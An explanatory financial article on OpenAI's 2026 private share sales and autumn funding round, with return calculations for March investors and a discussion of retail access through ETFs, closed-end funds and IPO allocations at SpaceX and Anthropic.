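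Some investors were still doubtful. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors* reports comments made to the Financial Times in April. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said that backing the March round meant assuming an IPO valuation of at least $1.2 trillion. That valuation would give March's buyers a 41% gain if OpenAI issued no more shares. Jai Das, president of the venture capital firm Sapphire Ventures, called OpenAI "the Netscape of AI", a reference to the early web browser company that lost out to Microsoft. Das had invested in neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Sarah Friar cited the $122 billion round as evidence of investors' confidence.

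OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company's growth had slowed in the first half of the year and picked up after it launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, according to Deutscher. Demand for OpenAI's shares also weakened but, according to Caplight, had partly recovered by September.

Investors then approached OpenAI about a new round. The Financial Times reported on 15 September that the early talks were at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. A day later The New York Times reported that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, because of its newest models and growing demand for its coding tool, Codex. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

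At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, someone who bought in March would have gained at most 76%, measured from the post-money valuation of $852 billion. The article says $1.5 trillion would roughly double OpenAI's previous valuation because it uses March's pre-money figure of $730 billion.

### How the autumn price came down

OpenAI fell short of a $1.5 trillion valuation. By 29 September it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of nearly $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). On 22 October Bloomberg and CNBC reported that it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Some investors had objected to the higher price, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026).

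OpenAI's revenue figures may have been one reason for their resistance. In September the company told investors that its annualised revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was $50 billion. That was nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, according to Landymore. Deutscher calls the $50 billion "net" revenue, so the two figures may not have measured the same thing. A buyer who had based an offer on the higher figure would still have had good reason to reconsider.

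Share prices of listed AI companies were also falling. On 30 October the Financial Times reported that some investors had reduced their commitments and that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell 2.9% that day and ended 7.8% below its record close of 6 October. OpenAI's valuation stayed at $1.25 trillion, and wealthy individuals were to be able to invest at that valuation later.

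The investors who agreed to this price may have had reasons besides the expected return. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were expected to put in the most, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. An investor whose country may also gain a large data-centre customer can afford to pay more for the shares than a bank client can, as the chip and cloud suppliers could in March.

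Existing shareholders also benefit from a high valuation. SoftBank, which owned about 13% of OpenAI, was among the expected investors. If OpenAI's valuation dropped from $1.25 trillion to $1 trillion, SoftBank's stake would lose about $32 billion on paper, so it would have some reason to invest in a new round to support the price. It may also believe OpenAI is worth that much, and there is no evidence that it invested only to support the price.

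### Has OpenAI raised $11 billion or $15 billion?

The better-supported figure is $11 billion. According to Deutscher, Bloomberg reported that investors had wired this amount on 6 November and that OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion more. Funding rounds often have a first close like this, in which the company takes the money that is ready and leaves the offer open to other investors.

Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduced a post on X that attributes the $15 billion figure to CNBC. The post does not explain what the figure includes. OpenAI may have received another $4 billion in the meantime, or CNBC may have included money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

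The Financial Times again reported $11 billion on 1 December, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). That figure was for the first close, so it does not rule out later commitments. But the newspaper also reported that OpenAI was having difficulty finding the rest of the $20 billion, which would be a little surprising if $15 billion had been in place since mid-November. Most likely, OpenAI had received $11 billion in cash, and the other $4 billion, if it existed, was promised but not yet paid.

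### Is $1.25 trillion before or after the new money?

The valuation is probably pre-money. CNBC reported in October that the figure did not include the new investment, according to Dina's article of 25 October. Bloomberg had said the same of the earlier figure of nearly $1.4 trillion. Both reports came out before the first close, and Bloomberg's sources warned in October that details could still change.

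Friar's public comments don't establish whether the $1.25 trillion valuation is pre-money or post-money. She said in November that the valuation was almost one and a half times that of the March round, according to EconoTimes, which fits both readings. The $1.25 trillion figure is 1.47 times March's $852 billion. If it is pre-money and OpenAI raises $20 billion, the post-money valuation will be $1.27 trillion, or 1.49 times March's.

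Shares bought in March gained up to 47% if the $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the $20 billion of new money, or up to 44% if it includes it.

### What $1 million became

The table assumes that a client invested $1 million at March's valuation of $852 billion and paid no fees, and that OpenAI has issued no shares since March except in the autumn round.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Basis | Value of the stake |
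|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $852 billion | Price of the March round | $1,000,000 |
| About 1 April | $765 billion | Bids for existing shares | $898,000 |
| Late April | $880 billion | Price on Forge Global | $1,033,000 |
| Mid-September | $1.2 trillion | Investors' proposal | $1,408,000 |
| 6 November | $1.25 trillion | Price paid in the first close | $1,467,000 |

The banks reportedly charged no carry, so the client should keep the whole gain, which was $467,000 in November. A 20% carry would have taken about $93,000 of that, leaving the client with $1,374,000. On the same assumptions, the $3 billion that all the banks' clients invested was worth about $4.4 billion.

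OpenAI is known to have raised billions of dollars at only the first and last valuations in the table. Even the last may not reflect the price a client could get. OpenAI had sold little more than half of the shares it was offering at that price, so it would probably have had to accept less to sell them all quickly. A March investor who wanted to sell would also have needed OpenAI's permission and would have been competing with OpenAI's own offer.

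Clients may not have seen these changes in their account statements. In *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*, Vikas Agarwal and colleagues found that mutual funds changed the recorded price of their private shares only once every two and a half quarters on average, with large jumps after new funding rounds. A bank's vehicle may follow its own rules, but if it updated prices as those funds did, the stake would have stayed near $1 million for months and then risen sharply in November.

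A client who had chosen Anthropic would have made far more. Morgan Stanley and Goldman offered its shares in February at a valuation of $380 billion, and the company listed in November at $1.5 trillion. If we assume that Anthropic's share count grew by 20% in between, $1 million became about $3.3 million at the IPO price. Goldman's proposed carry of 17.5% would have taken about $400,000, leaving a profit of roughly $1.9 million before the management fee. That is four times the profit on OpenAI, so the choice of company mattered much more than the fees.

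### How new shares reduce the gain

OpenAI has almost certainly issued other shares since March. It pays its staff partly in stock, and according to Dina's September article, it has spent billions buying start-ups, which companies often pay for with shares. When a company gives shares to employees, its value is divided among more shares, so each one is worth less than the headline valuation suggests.

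The March round implies about 1.24 billion shares ($852 billion ÷ $687.69). If that number had not changed, the valuation of $1.25 trillion would mean about $1,009 a share. If OpenAI had issued 5% more shares to staff and the owners of start-ups, the price would be about $961.

By contrast, if OpenAI sells a new investor a share for $1,009, it receives $1,009 in cash, so the existing shares keep their value. But the sale increases the number of shares, which raises the valuation OpenAI needs for March's buyers to get their money back.

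The table combines the two effects. It assumes that OpenAI issues the other shares before the autumn round, then raises $20 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion.

| Other shares issued since March | Value of $1 million at the autumn price | Break-even valuation at the IPO, before new money |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,467,000 | $866 billion |
| 5% | $1,397,000 | $909 billion |
| 10% | $1,334,000 | $952 billion |

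Press reports often quote an IPO valuation that includes the money raised in the IPO. If OpenAI had issued 5% more shares and then raised $50 billion by listing, the break-even figure on that basis would be $959 billion. The banks' clients could therefore have a loss even if OpenAI's reported valuation at listing were $900 billion, above March's $852 billion.

OpenAI is likely to need much more money before it makes a profit. Its operating loss was about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, more than the $11 billion raised in the first close. The loss includes shares given to staff, which use no cash but increase the share count. If later investors pay more than $687.69 a share, March's buyers can still make a profit, but they will own a smaller part of the company.

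### The postponed listing

An IPO is the most likely way for the banks' clients to turn their shares into cash. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June, which lets the SEC review a draft prospectus before the public sees it. The company must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Clients who have not seen OpenAI's full accounts could then read them.

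OpenAI had expected to list in 2026, but its advisers were urging caution by late June. SpaceX had just raised more than $85 billion in its IPO, and its shares had fallen 24% from their peak within a week, according to Quartz (2026). Technology stocks were also volatile, which raised doubts about whether individuals would buy OpenAI's shares at the price it wanted. Reuters reported at the time that Friar had told some associates OpenAI was aiming for 2027.

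In a note on the second quarter, PitchBook also predicted a later listing, moving its estimate of a realistic date from the end of 2026 to the middle or end of 2027. Its analysts argued that OpenAI's infrastructure obligations were fixed while its revenue was not, and that investors needed several more quarters of results to judge whether the spending would pay off.

Friar told staff in August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", according to CNBC. In September Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". One person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the extra money from the autumn round could let OpenAI delay its IPO by one or two quarters. The Financial Times reported on 1 December that the company was now planning to list in the first half of 2027.

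The delay lowers the clients' annual return even if the price does not change. A 47% gain by the end of 2026 would have taken nine months. If the same gain takes until the end of June 2027, it amounts to about 36% a year. The clients will probably have to wait longer, because existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for about 180 days after an IPO. If OpenAI lists between January and June 2027 and uses the usual period, the clients could first sell between July and December 2027.

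### Doubts about the price in December

The Financial Times report of 1 December gave the most pessimistic account of the autumn round so far. According to Faisal's summary of it, OpenAI had extended the deadline for investors after failing to raise even its reduced target of $20 billion. A financial adviser told the paper that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" to get existing investors to take part.

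This is a big change from March, when wealthy individuals bought three times as many shares as OpenAI had planned to sell them. But it is one adviser's experience, and that adviser may have only a few clients and may not work with any of the three banks. OpenAI cut both its price and its target and still needed more time, which is a stronger sign of weak demand.

Anthropic's IPO had made the price of OpenAI's shares harder to defend. Investors had first expected Anthropic to be valued at $2 trillion, and it listed at $1.5 trillion. It still raised $81 billion according to Landymore, and more than $100 billion according to Faisal. Anthropic's operating loss was about $567 million in the latest quarter, compared with OpenAI's $13.5 billion. Investors who wanted a stake in a leading AI company could now buy shares in one that was losing far less money, and could sell them on any trading day.

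OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that its annualised revenue had risen by more than 70% in the third quarter and that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled. It had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of whom were paying. It expected revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026.

Friar told CNBC that OpenAI's business had grown 70% from one quarter to the next. That fits the company's March 2026 revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, much better than Deutscher's report of a 77% rise to $50 billion over a full year. Deutscher's figures would put annualised revenue at about $28 billion in September 2025, so revenue would have had to fall over the winter to reach the March level.

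OpenAI's revenue has therefore grown faster than its share price. The March valuation was about 36 times annualised revenue, and the autumn valuation is 25 times. The multiple fell perhaps because investors doubt that the growth will last or that it will ever cover OpenAI's costs. The March buyers have gained only because revenue rose enough to outweigh the lower multiple.

Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless investors became more positive about AI. The newspaper's deals newsletter, however, said it was too soon to conclude that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026).

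Investors who bought in the autumn would lose money if OpenAI listed below $1.25 trillion, but those who bought in March might not. If OpenAI had completed its $20 billion round and issued 5% more shares by the time it listed, the March client's stake would be worth about $1.1 million at a pre-IPO-money valuation of $1 trillion, and about $880,000 at $800 billion.

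## Did the sale widen ownership of OpenAI?

The bank placement widened ownership of OpenAI only slightly. It sold about 0.35% of the company to people who were already rich, probably a few thousand of them. Three exchange-traded funds that bought OpenAI shares at the same time were open to anyone with a brokerage account, but $1,000 invested in one of them bought only about $30 of OpenAI. OpenAI has promised to reserve shares for individuals in its IPO, which could reach far more people.

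### Friar's case for access

In its announcement of 31 March, OpenAI wrote of "broadening ownership" so that more people could share in the gains from AI. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity should include "access to the economic upside" as well as to the technology.

A week later Friar told CNBC that she cared about individual investors partly because AI companies need to earn the public's trust. "It has to be that everyone partakes," she said, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI plans retail IPO share allocation, CFO says* (2026), a blog repost of a report on the interview. She did not want a very small group to benefit and leave everyone else behind. She also pointed to her time as finance chief of the payments company Square as a sign that a company can include individuals.

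People who waited for Square's IPO paid 42% less per share than those who had bought privately a year earlier. Square's history therefore supports reserving IPO shares for individuals, but not selling to them in a late private round, as OpenAI did through the banks.

The OpenAI Foundation could also spread the company's gains. Its stake was worth about 60 times what the banks' clients invested, and if the foundation spends that money well, it could help people who will never own a share. Unlike shareholders, who can use their profits as they like, these people would have no control over how the money was spent, but they would not need savings to benefit.

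The argument about trust is weaker, because owning shares gives people a reason to want OpenAI's share price to rise but does not make its products safer or its management more honest. Friar accepted that the placement, which was open only to the wealthy, did not let everyone take part. She called widening access one of her main priorities, according to Wealth Professional.

### How many households could have bought through a bank?

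In 2022, 18.5% of US households, or roughly 24 million, met the accredited investor test. If the banks sold only to accredited investors, about that many households at most could have bought shares.

The true figure must be much lower, because the three banks sold to clients of their wealth businesses. A typical Morgan Stanley client, with $20 million or more, is well within the richest 1%. Some clients with less may have been able to buy, especially at JPMorgan, whose requirements are unknown. But if the banks used pooled vehicles for qualified purchasers, the $5 million minimum excluded all but a few percent of households.

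Being eligible also didn't guarantee an offer. A dentist with $1.5 million in an ordinary brokerage account is an accredited investor, but no private banker would have called her about OpenAI. The company announced the sale only after it was over.

At an average investment of $1 million, the buyers would make up one in 44,000 US households, even if they all lived in the United States. At an average of $100,000, which would be low for these banks, they would make up one in 4,400.

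### The ARK funds

On the day the March round closed, OpenAI also announced that several funds run by ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's investment firm, would hold its shares. These were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), portfolios of investments whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy the funds' shares, with no wealth test.

ARK Innovation (ARKK), ARK Next Generation Internet (ARKW) and ARK Fintech Innovation (ARKF) together invested about $240 million in OpenAI. The sale through the banks was more than 12 times as large. OpenAI made up 3.1% of ARKK's holdings and 3.0% of each of the other two funds', according to Stocktwits' *Cathie Wood Makes $240M Bet In OpenAI's Mammoth Fundraise As IPO Looms*.

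ARK's purchase is also good evidence that the banks' clients paid $687.69 per unit, the price in Amazon's contract. ARK's funds acquired 348,995 units, according to Particle.news' *ARK Invest Tilts Toward AI With CoreWeave Buy*. Dividing $240 million by that number gives the same price to the cent. The $240 million may be rounded, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Like the banks' clients, ARK joined the round after the anchor investors had set the price.

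ARK had offered individuals a stake in OpenAI before. Its ARK Venture Fund invested through a special purpose vehicle in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI had recently let employees sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about a tenth of its March 2026 valuation. The Venture Fund is an interval fund, so it buys back only a limited number of its shares at set times. Because investors cannot all leave at once, the fund can put much of its money into private companies.

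ETFs are more restricted, because an SEC rule bars mutual funds and most ETFs from buying an illiquid investment if the purchase would put more than 15% of the fund's net assets in such investments. An investment is illiquid if the fund does not expect to be able to sell it within seven days without significantly changing its price. OpenAI shares almost certainly meet that definition, because their owners need the company's consent to sell.

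The rule exists because these funds must be able to pay investors who want to leave. Suppose a $1 billion fund owns $30 million of OpenAI shares, and investors withdraw $800 million. If the fund sells listed shares to pay them, its OpenAI stake grows from 3% to 15% of the fund, leaving the remaining investors with a much larger share of their money in assets that are hard to sell. If withdrawals or price changes push a fund over the limit, it does not have to sell at once, but it must tell its board and the SEC and plan how to get back below 15%.

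The shares are also hard to value. An ETF values its holdings every trading day, using market prices for listed shares. OpenAI's shares have no such price, so US rules require the fund's board, or the manager under the board's supervision, to estimate a fair value in good faith. They can start from the price in the latest funding round, but the estimate can become outdated before the next one.

If ARKK had still valued OpenAI at March's price when investors agreed to pay up to 47% more in the autumn, the fund would have been undervalued by about 1.5%. Anyone who bought the fund's shares then would have got a small discount at the expense of existing investors. This hardly matters with OpenAI at 3% of the fund, but it would matter if private shares made up half of it.

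According to Coinlive, Bloomberg ETF analyst Eric Balchunas said this was the fourth ETF exposure to a private company of this kind and would not be the last.

### What $1,000 bought

Someone who put $1,000 into ARKK at the start of April got about $31 of OpenAI, or less than a twentieth of a share. The same amount put into ARKW or ARKF bought $30 of OpenAI. To get $1,000 of OpenAI, they would have needed to put more than $32,000 into ARKK.

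Whether the investor makes money therefore depends on the rest of the fund. If ARKK kept all its shares, the autumn price added at most $15 to a $1,000 investment. According to ARK Invest's *ARK Venture Fund 1st Quarter 2026 Update* (2026), ARKK fell by 12.22% in the first quarter of 2026, which would have cost the same investor $122. OpenAI's shares would have to be worth nearly five times as much to offset one such quarter.

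Diversification also protects investors. If OpenAI failed completely, the ARKK investor would lose $31, while a bank client who had put $1 million into the shares could lose all of it. A small saver should probably not have much more than 3% of their money in one unprofitable private company. But a holding that small also gives the fund's investors little of OpenAI's "economic upside".

The ETFs may still have added more owners than the banks did, if indirect ownership counts. Their combined assets were about $8 billion, judging by the size and weight of their OpenAI stake. If the average investor had $10,000 in them, 800,000 people would have gotten a stake in OpenAI worth about $300 each. The actual number is unknown, and many of them had bought the funds for other reasons and may not have noticed that OpenAI was added.

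### Robinhood's fund and other routes

Robinhood's Ventures Fund I, by contrast, is a closed-end fund. It sold a fixed number of shares, which now trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Investors who want to leave sell their shares to other investors, so the fund never has to sell its holdings to pay them, and the 15% limit does not apply. Morningstar reported in the spring that the fund offered exposure to private companies such as Databricks, Stripe and ElevenLabs, and that after a bumpy start it was trading only slightly above its initial price of $25.

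The weakness of this design is that the share price can move far from the value of the fund's investments. If a closed-end fund owns $25 of assets per share and excited buyers push the price to $40, a new investor pays $1.60 for each dollar of assets. That investor can lose money when the excitement fades, even if every company in the fund does well.

People could also hold a small indirect stake in OpenAI through listed companies that had invested in it, such as SoftBank, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Millions of savers hold some of these companies through pensions and index funds. But their share prices depend on many other things besides OpenAI. Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic, and Bercea notes in *Anthropic IPO*, a guide on a financial comparison site, that Amazon's shareholders own part of a whole business in which Anthropic is only one factor.

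Unauthorised sellers offer more concentrated exposure to OpenAI, but at much greater risk. In May 2026 Anthropic named eight firms that it said were offering its shares in breach of its transfer restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026). OpenAI had issued a similar warning about its own shares. For someone with a few thousand dollars who wanted more than 3% exposure to OpenAI, the safe choice was usually to wait for the IPO.

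### The promise of IPO shares

On 8 April Friar told CNBC that OpenAI would "for sure" keep some of its IPO shares for individuals, but she gave no percentage. She compared OpenAI with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which was then planning to offer individuals about 30% of its IPO. Business Today's *OpenAI IPO strategy to include retail investors, says CFO Sarah Friar* (2026) reports that she said "I hope everyone wants to own part of ChatGPT" and added that being a consumer brand helps.

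The promise is vague enough that OpenAI could keep it by doing what most companies do, since individuals typically get 5% to 10% of the shares in an IPO, according to Babu. Friar's comparison with SpaceX suggests that she had more than that in mind. *Get your slice* (Renaissance Capital, 2025) reported that reserving shares for individuals was becoming more common before her promise, partly because many individual investors are also the companies' customers.

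OpenAI has since postponed its listing to 2027, but the two largest IPOs in history have taken place in the meantime and show how such a promise can turn out.

| IPO | Share planned for individuals | Share they received | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US IPO | – | 5–10% | – |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | 30% | About 20% | $17 billion |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 15–20% | About 15% | $12–14 billion |
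| OpenAI | No figure given | No IPO yet | – |

Dina's *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026) gives SpaceX's plan and final share, and relays a Bloomberg report on Anthropic's plan. Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026) attributes the figure of about 15% for Anthropic to unnamed sources. That figure is consistent with the final prospectus, which according to Bercea gives only a ceiling of less than 20%. The dollar value of the 15% depends on whether it includes the extra shares that the underwriters bought. With those shares, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026).

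Each of these IPOs placed at least four times as much stock with individuals as OpenAI's banks did, and the entry requirements were far lower. For the SpaceX IPO, Charles Schwab required customers to have $100,000 in their accounts, while Fidelity cut its minimum from $500,000 to $2,000, according to Fortune (2026). Robinhood, SoFi and E*TRADE had no minimum. Every eligible customer of these five brokers who asked for shares got at least one, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026).

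Most individuals got only a fraction of the shares they had ordered, according to the Star-Telegram. Steven Quirk, Robinhood's chief brokerage officer, said that every customer who wanted Anthropic shares received at least one but that demand far exceeded supply, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026). The same article reports that more than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that applied got nothing. Individuals were therefore more likely than institutions to receive shares, though perhaps only $83 worth.

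An IPO lets everyone buy eventually, but people who receive shares at the offer price have an advantage over those who buy minutes later. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, up 17.1%, and SpaceX's rose 19.2% on theirs, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*. A customer allocated one Anthropic share made $14.17 on paper, while someone who bought at the first market price of $111.50 was down 13% by the close.

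Individuals could not always take this profit freely. Brokers that sold SpaceX shares could restrict access to future IPOs for customers who sold too soon, the Star-Telegram reported. At Anthropic, current and former staff and some directors could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to Bercea. If the brokers applied the same rules to Anthropic's shares, they were discouraging small investors from selling on a day when insiders could.

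A company also sells only a small part of itself in an IPO, so a percentage of the offering is a much smaller percentage of the company. Individuals received 15% of Anthropic's offering but a little under 1% of the company, counting all the shares it had promised to staff and others. If OpenAI raised $50 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and sold 15% of the offering to individuals, they would get $7.5 billion of shares, or 0.6% of the company. That is less than twice the percentage that the banks' clients bought in March, but the shares could go to millions of people.

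### Do ordinary savers miss out?

Supporters of wider access say that companies now stay private for longer, so most people can buy only after the fastest growth is over. ARK makes this argument for its own funds, saying that much of the value from innovation arises before companies go public, according to RankiaPro. Hester Peirce, who has served as an SEC commissioner, has long criticised the accredited investor test because it uses wealth to decide who may invest. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, wants people to be able to qualify by passing an exam. ARK and Robinhood both earn money when more people buy such investments, so the argument is worth checking against actual returns.

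Anthropic is their best example. The law kept most people out of its February sale, and the rich clients who bought shares then had roughly tripled their money by November. Someone who had to wait for the IPO and received shares in it had gained 17% by the end of the first day of trading.

The argument applies less well to OpenAI's bank placement. By March 2026, the company's valuation had risen about tenfold in two years, partly because investors had put in new money. Individuals who bought at the $852 billion valuation got none of that earlier growth. For them to share in it, OpenAI would have had to let them invest years earlier, when it was also much more likely to fail.

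Ordinary investors who wait for an IPO can sometimes still share in a company's growth. Most of Facebook's rise in value came after it listed. Morgan Stanley clients who bought Uber shares before its IPO paid more than the IPO price, so they would have done better to wait. These examples don't show what private shares return on average, because companies that become famous are mostly the ones that succeeded. A saver with access to many private companies would also have bought into some that failed.

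### Who bears the risk?

Critics worry that late private sales pass risk to people who know little about the company. The Financial Times warned that individuals often have fewer protections than earlier backers, according to Wealth Professional. State regulators have similar concerns, and their association, the North American Securities Administrators Association, has argued for years that the SEC should raise its wealth thresholds for investors to account for inflation. This would exclude many people who now qualify, because a net worth of $1 million in the early 1980s is equivalent to more than $3 million today.

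Peirce's side can reply that adults may already put all their savings into a volatile listed share or a cryptocurrency, so banning them from private shares protects them from only one kind of bad decision. That is a fair point about consistency, but there is a reason for the rules to treat listed and private shares differently, because shareholders in a listed company can read audited accounts and sell within seconds.

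Professional managers could solve part of the problem. ARK can study OpenAI more closely than most of its investors could, and its other holdings limit their losses if it is wrong about OpenAI. But ARK paid the same $687.69 as everyone else, so investing through it does less to address the concern about price.

An objection that is harder to answer is that individuals may mostly see the deals that professionals find too expensive, because a company with plenty of institutional money has little need for individual investors. OpenAI's history partly fits this pattern. It sold to institutions in August 2025, when demand far exceeded supply, and turned to rich individuals in 2026, when demand was weaker.

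Anthropic's case is strong evidence against a general rule, however, because the banks offered its shares to their clients when investors were competing to buy them. Individuals sometimes get access to the best deals, at least if they are rich enough. Only data on many such sales could show which case is more typical.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Business Insider that individuals' money in IPOs is "less sensitive to price", which lets banks charge more than institutions alone would support, according to Dina. Friar could answer that Anthropic's and SpaceX's shares both rose on their first day, so individuals who received shares in the IPOs paid less than the market was willing to. So many institutions failed to get Anthropic shares that the banks can hardly have needed individuals to sell the offering at $83. But SpaceX's shares soon fell well below their peak, and a first-day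 price is weak evidence of a company's worth when eager individuals have helped push it up.

In an October letter to Anthropic, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how the company would justify a valuation of up to $2 trillion and how it could ensure that its technology would not threaten humanity. She wrote that such risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they become bound up with public markets, according to Dina. By her reasoning, spreading AI shares widely could also spread the losses if the industry fails. Friar's view implies the opposite danger, that the industry succeeds and most people own none of it. Both fears could be reasonable, and a small holding in a diversified fund is a modest response to each.

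### Shareholders as allies

OpenAI had its own reasons to want individual investors. The Next Web wrote that the March sale created a group of individual supporters with a financial interest in the IPO's success. They may buy more shares when the company lists and be less willing to sell when the price falls. They might also oppose regulation that would reduce OpenAI's profits.

Friar hopes to build trust by letting people share in the gains from AI, and a critic would describe the same aim as winning their goodwill with shares. OpenAI's treatment of its small shareholders, for example the information it gives them and the price it charges, would show which description is more accurate.

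The criticism applies only weakly to the bank placement, because a few thousand rich clients are not much of a political constituency, and what OpenAI gained from them was mainly the $3 billion. It applies more strongly to the promised IPO shares, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and if 1% of them bought shares, OpenAI would have over 10 million shareholders.
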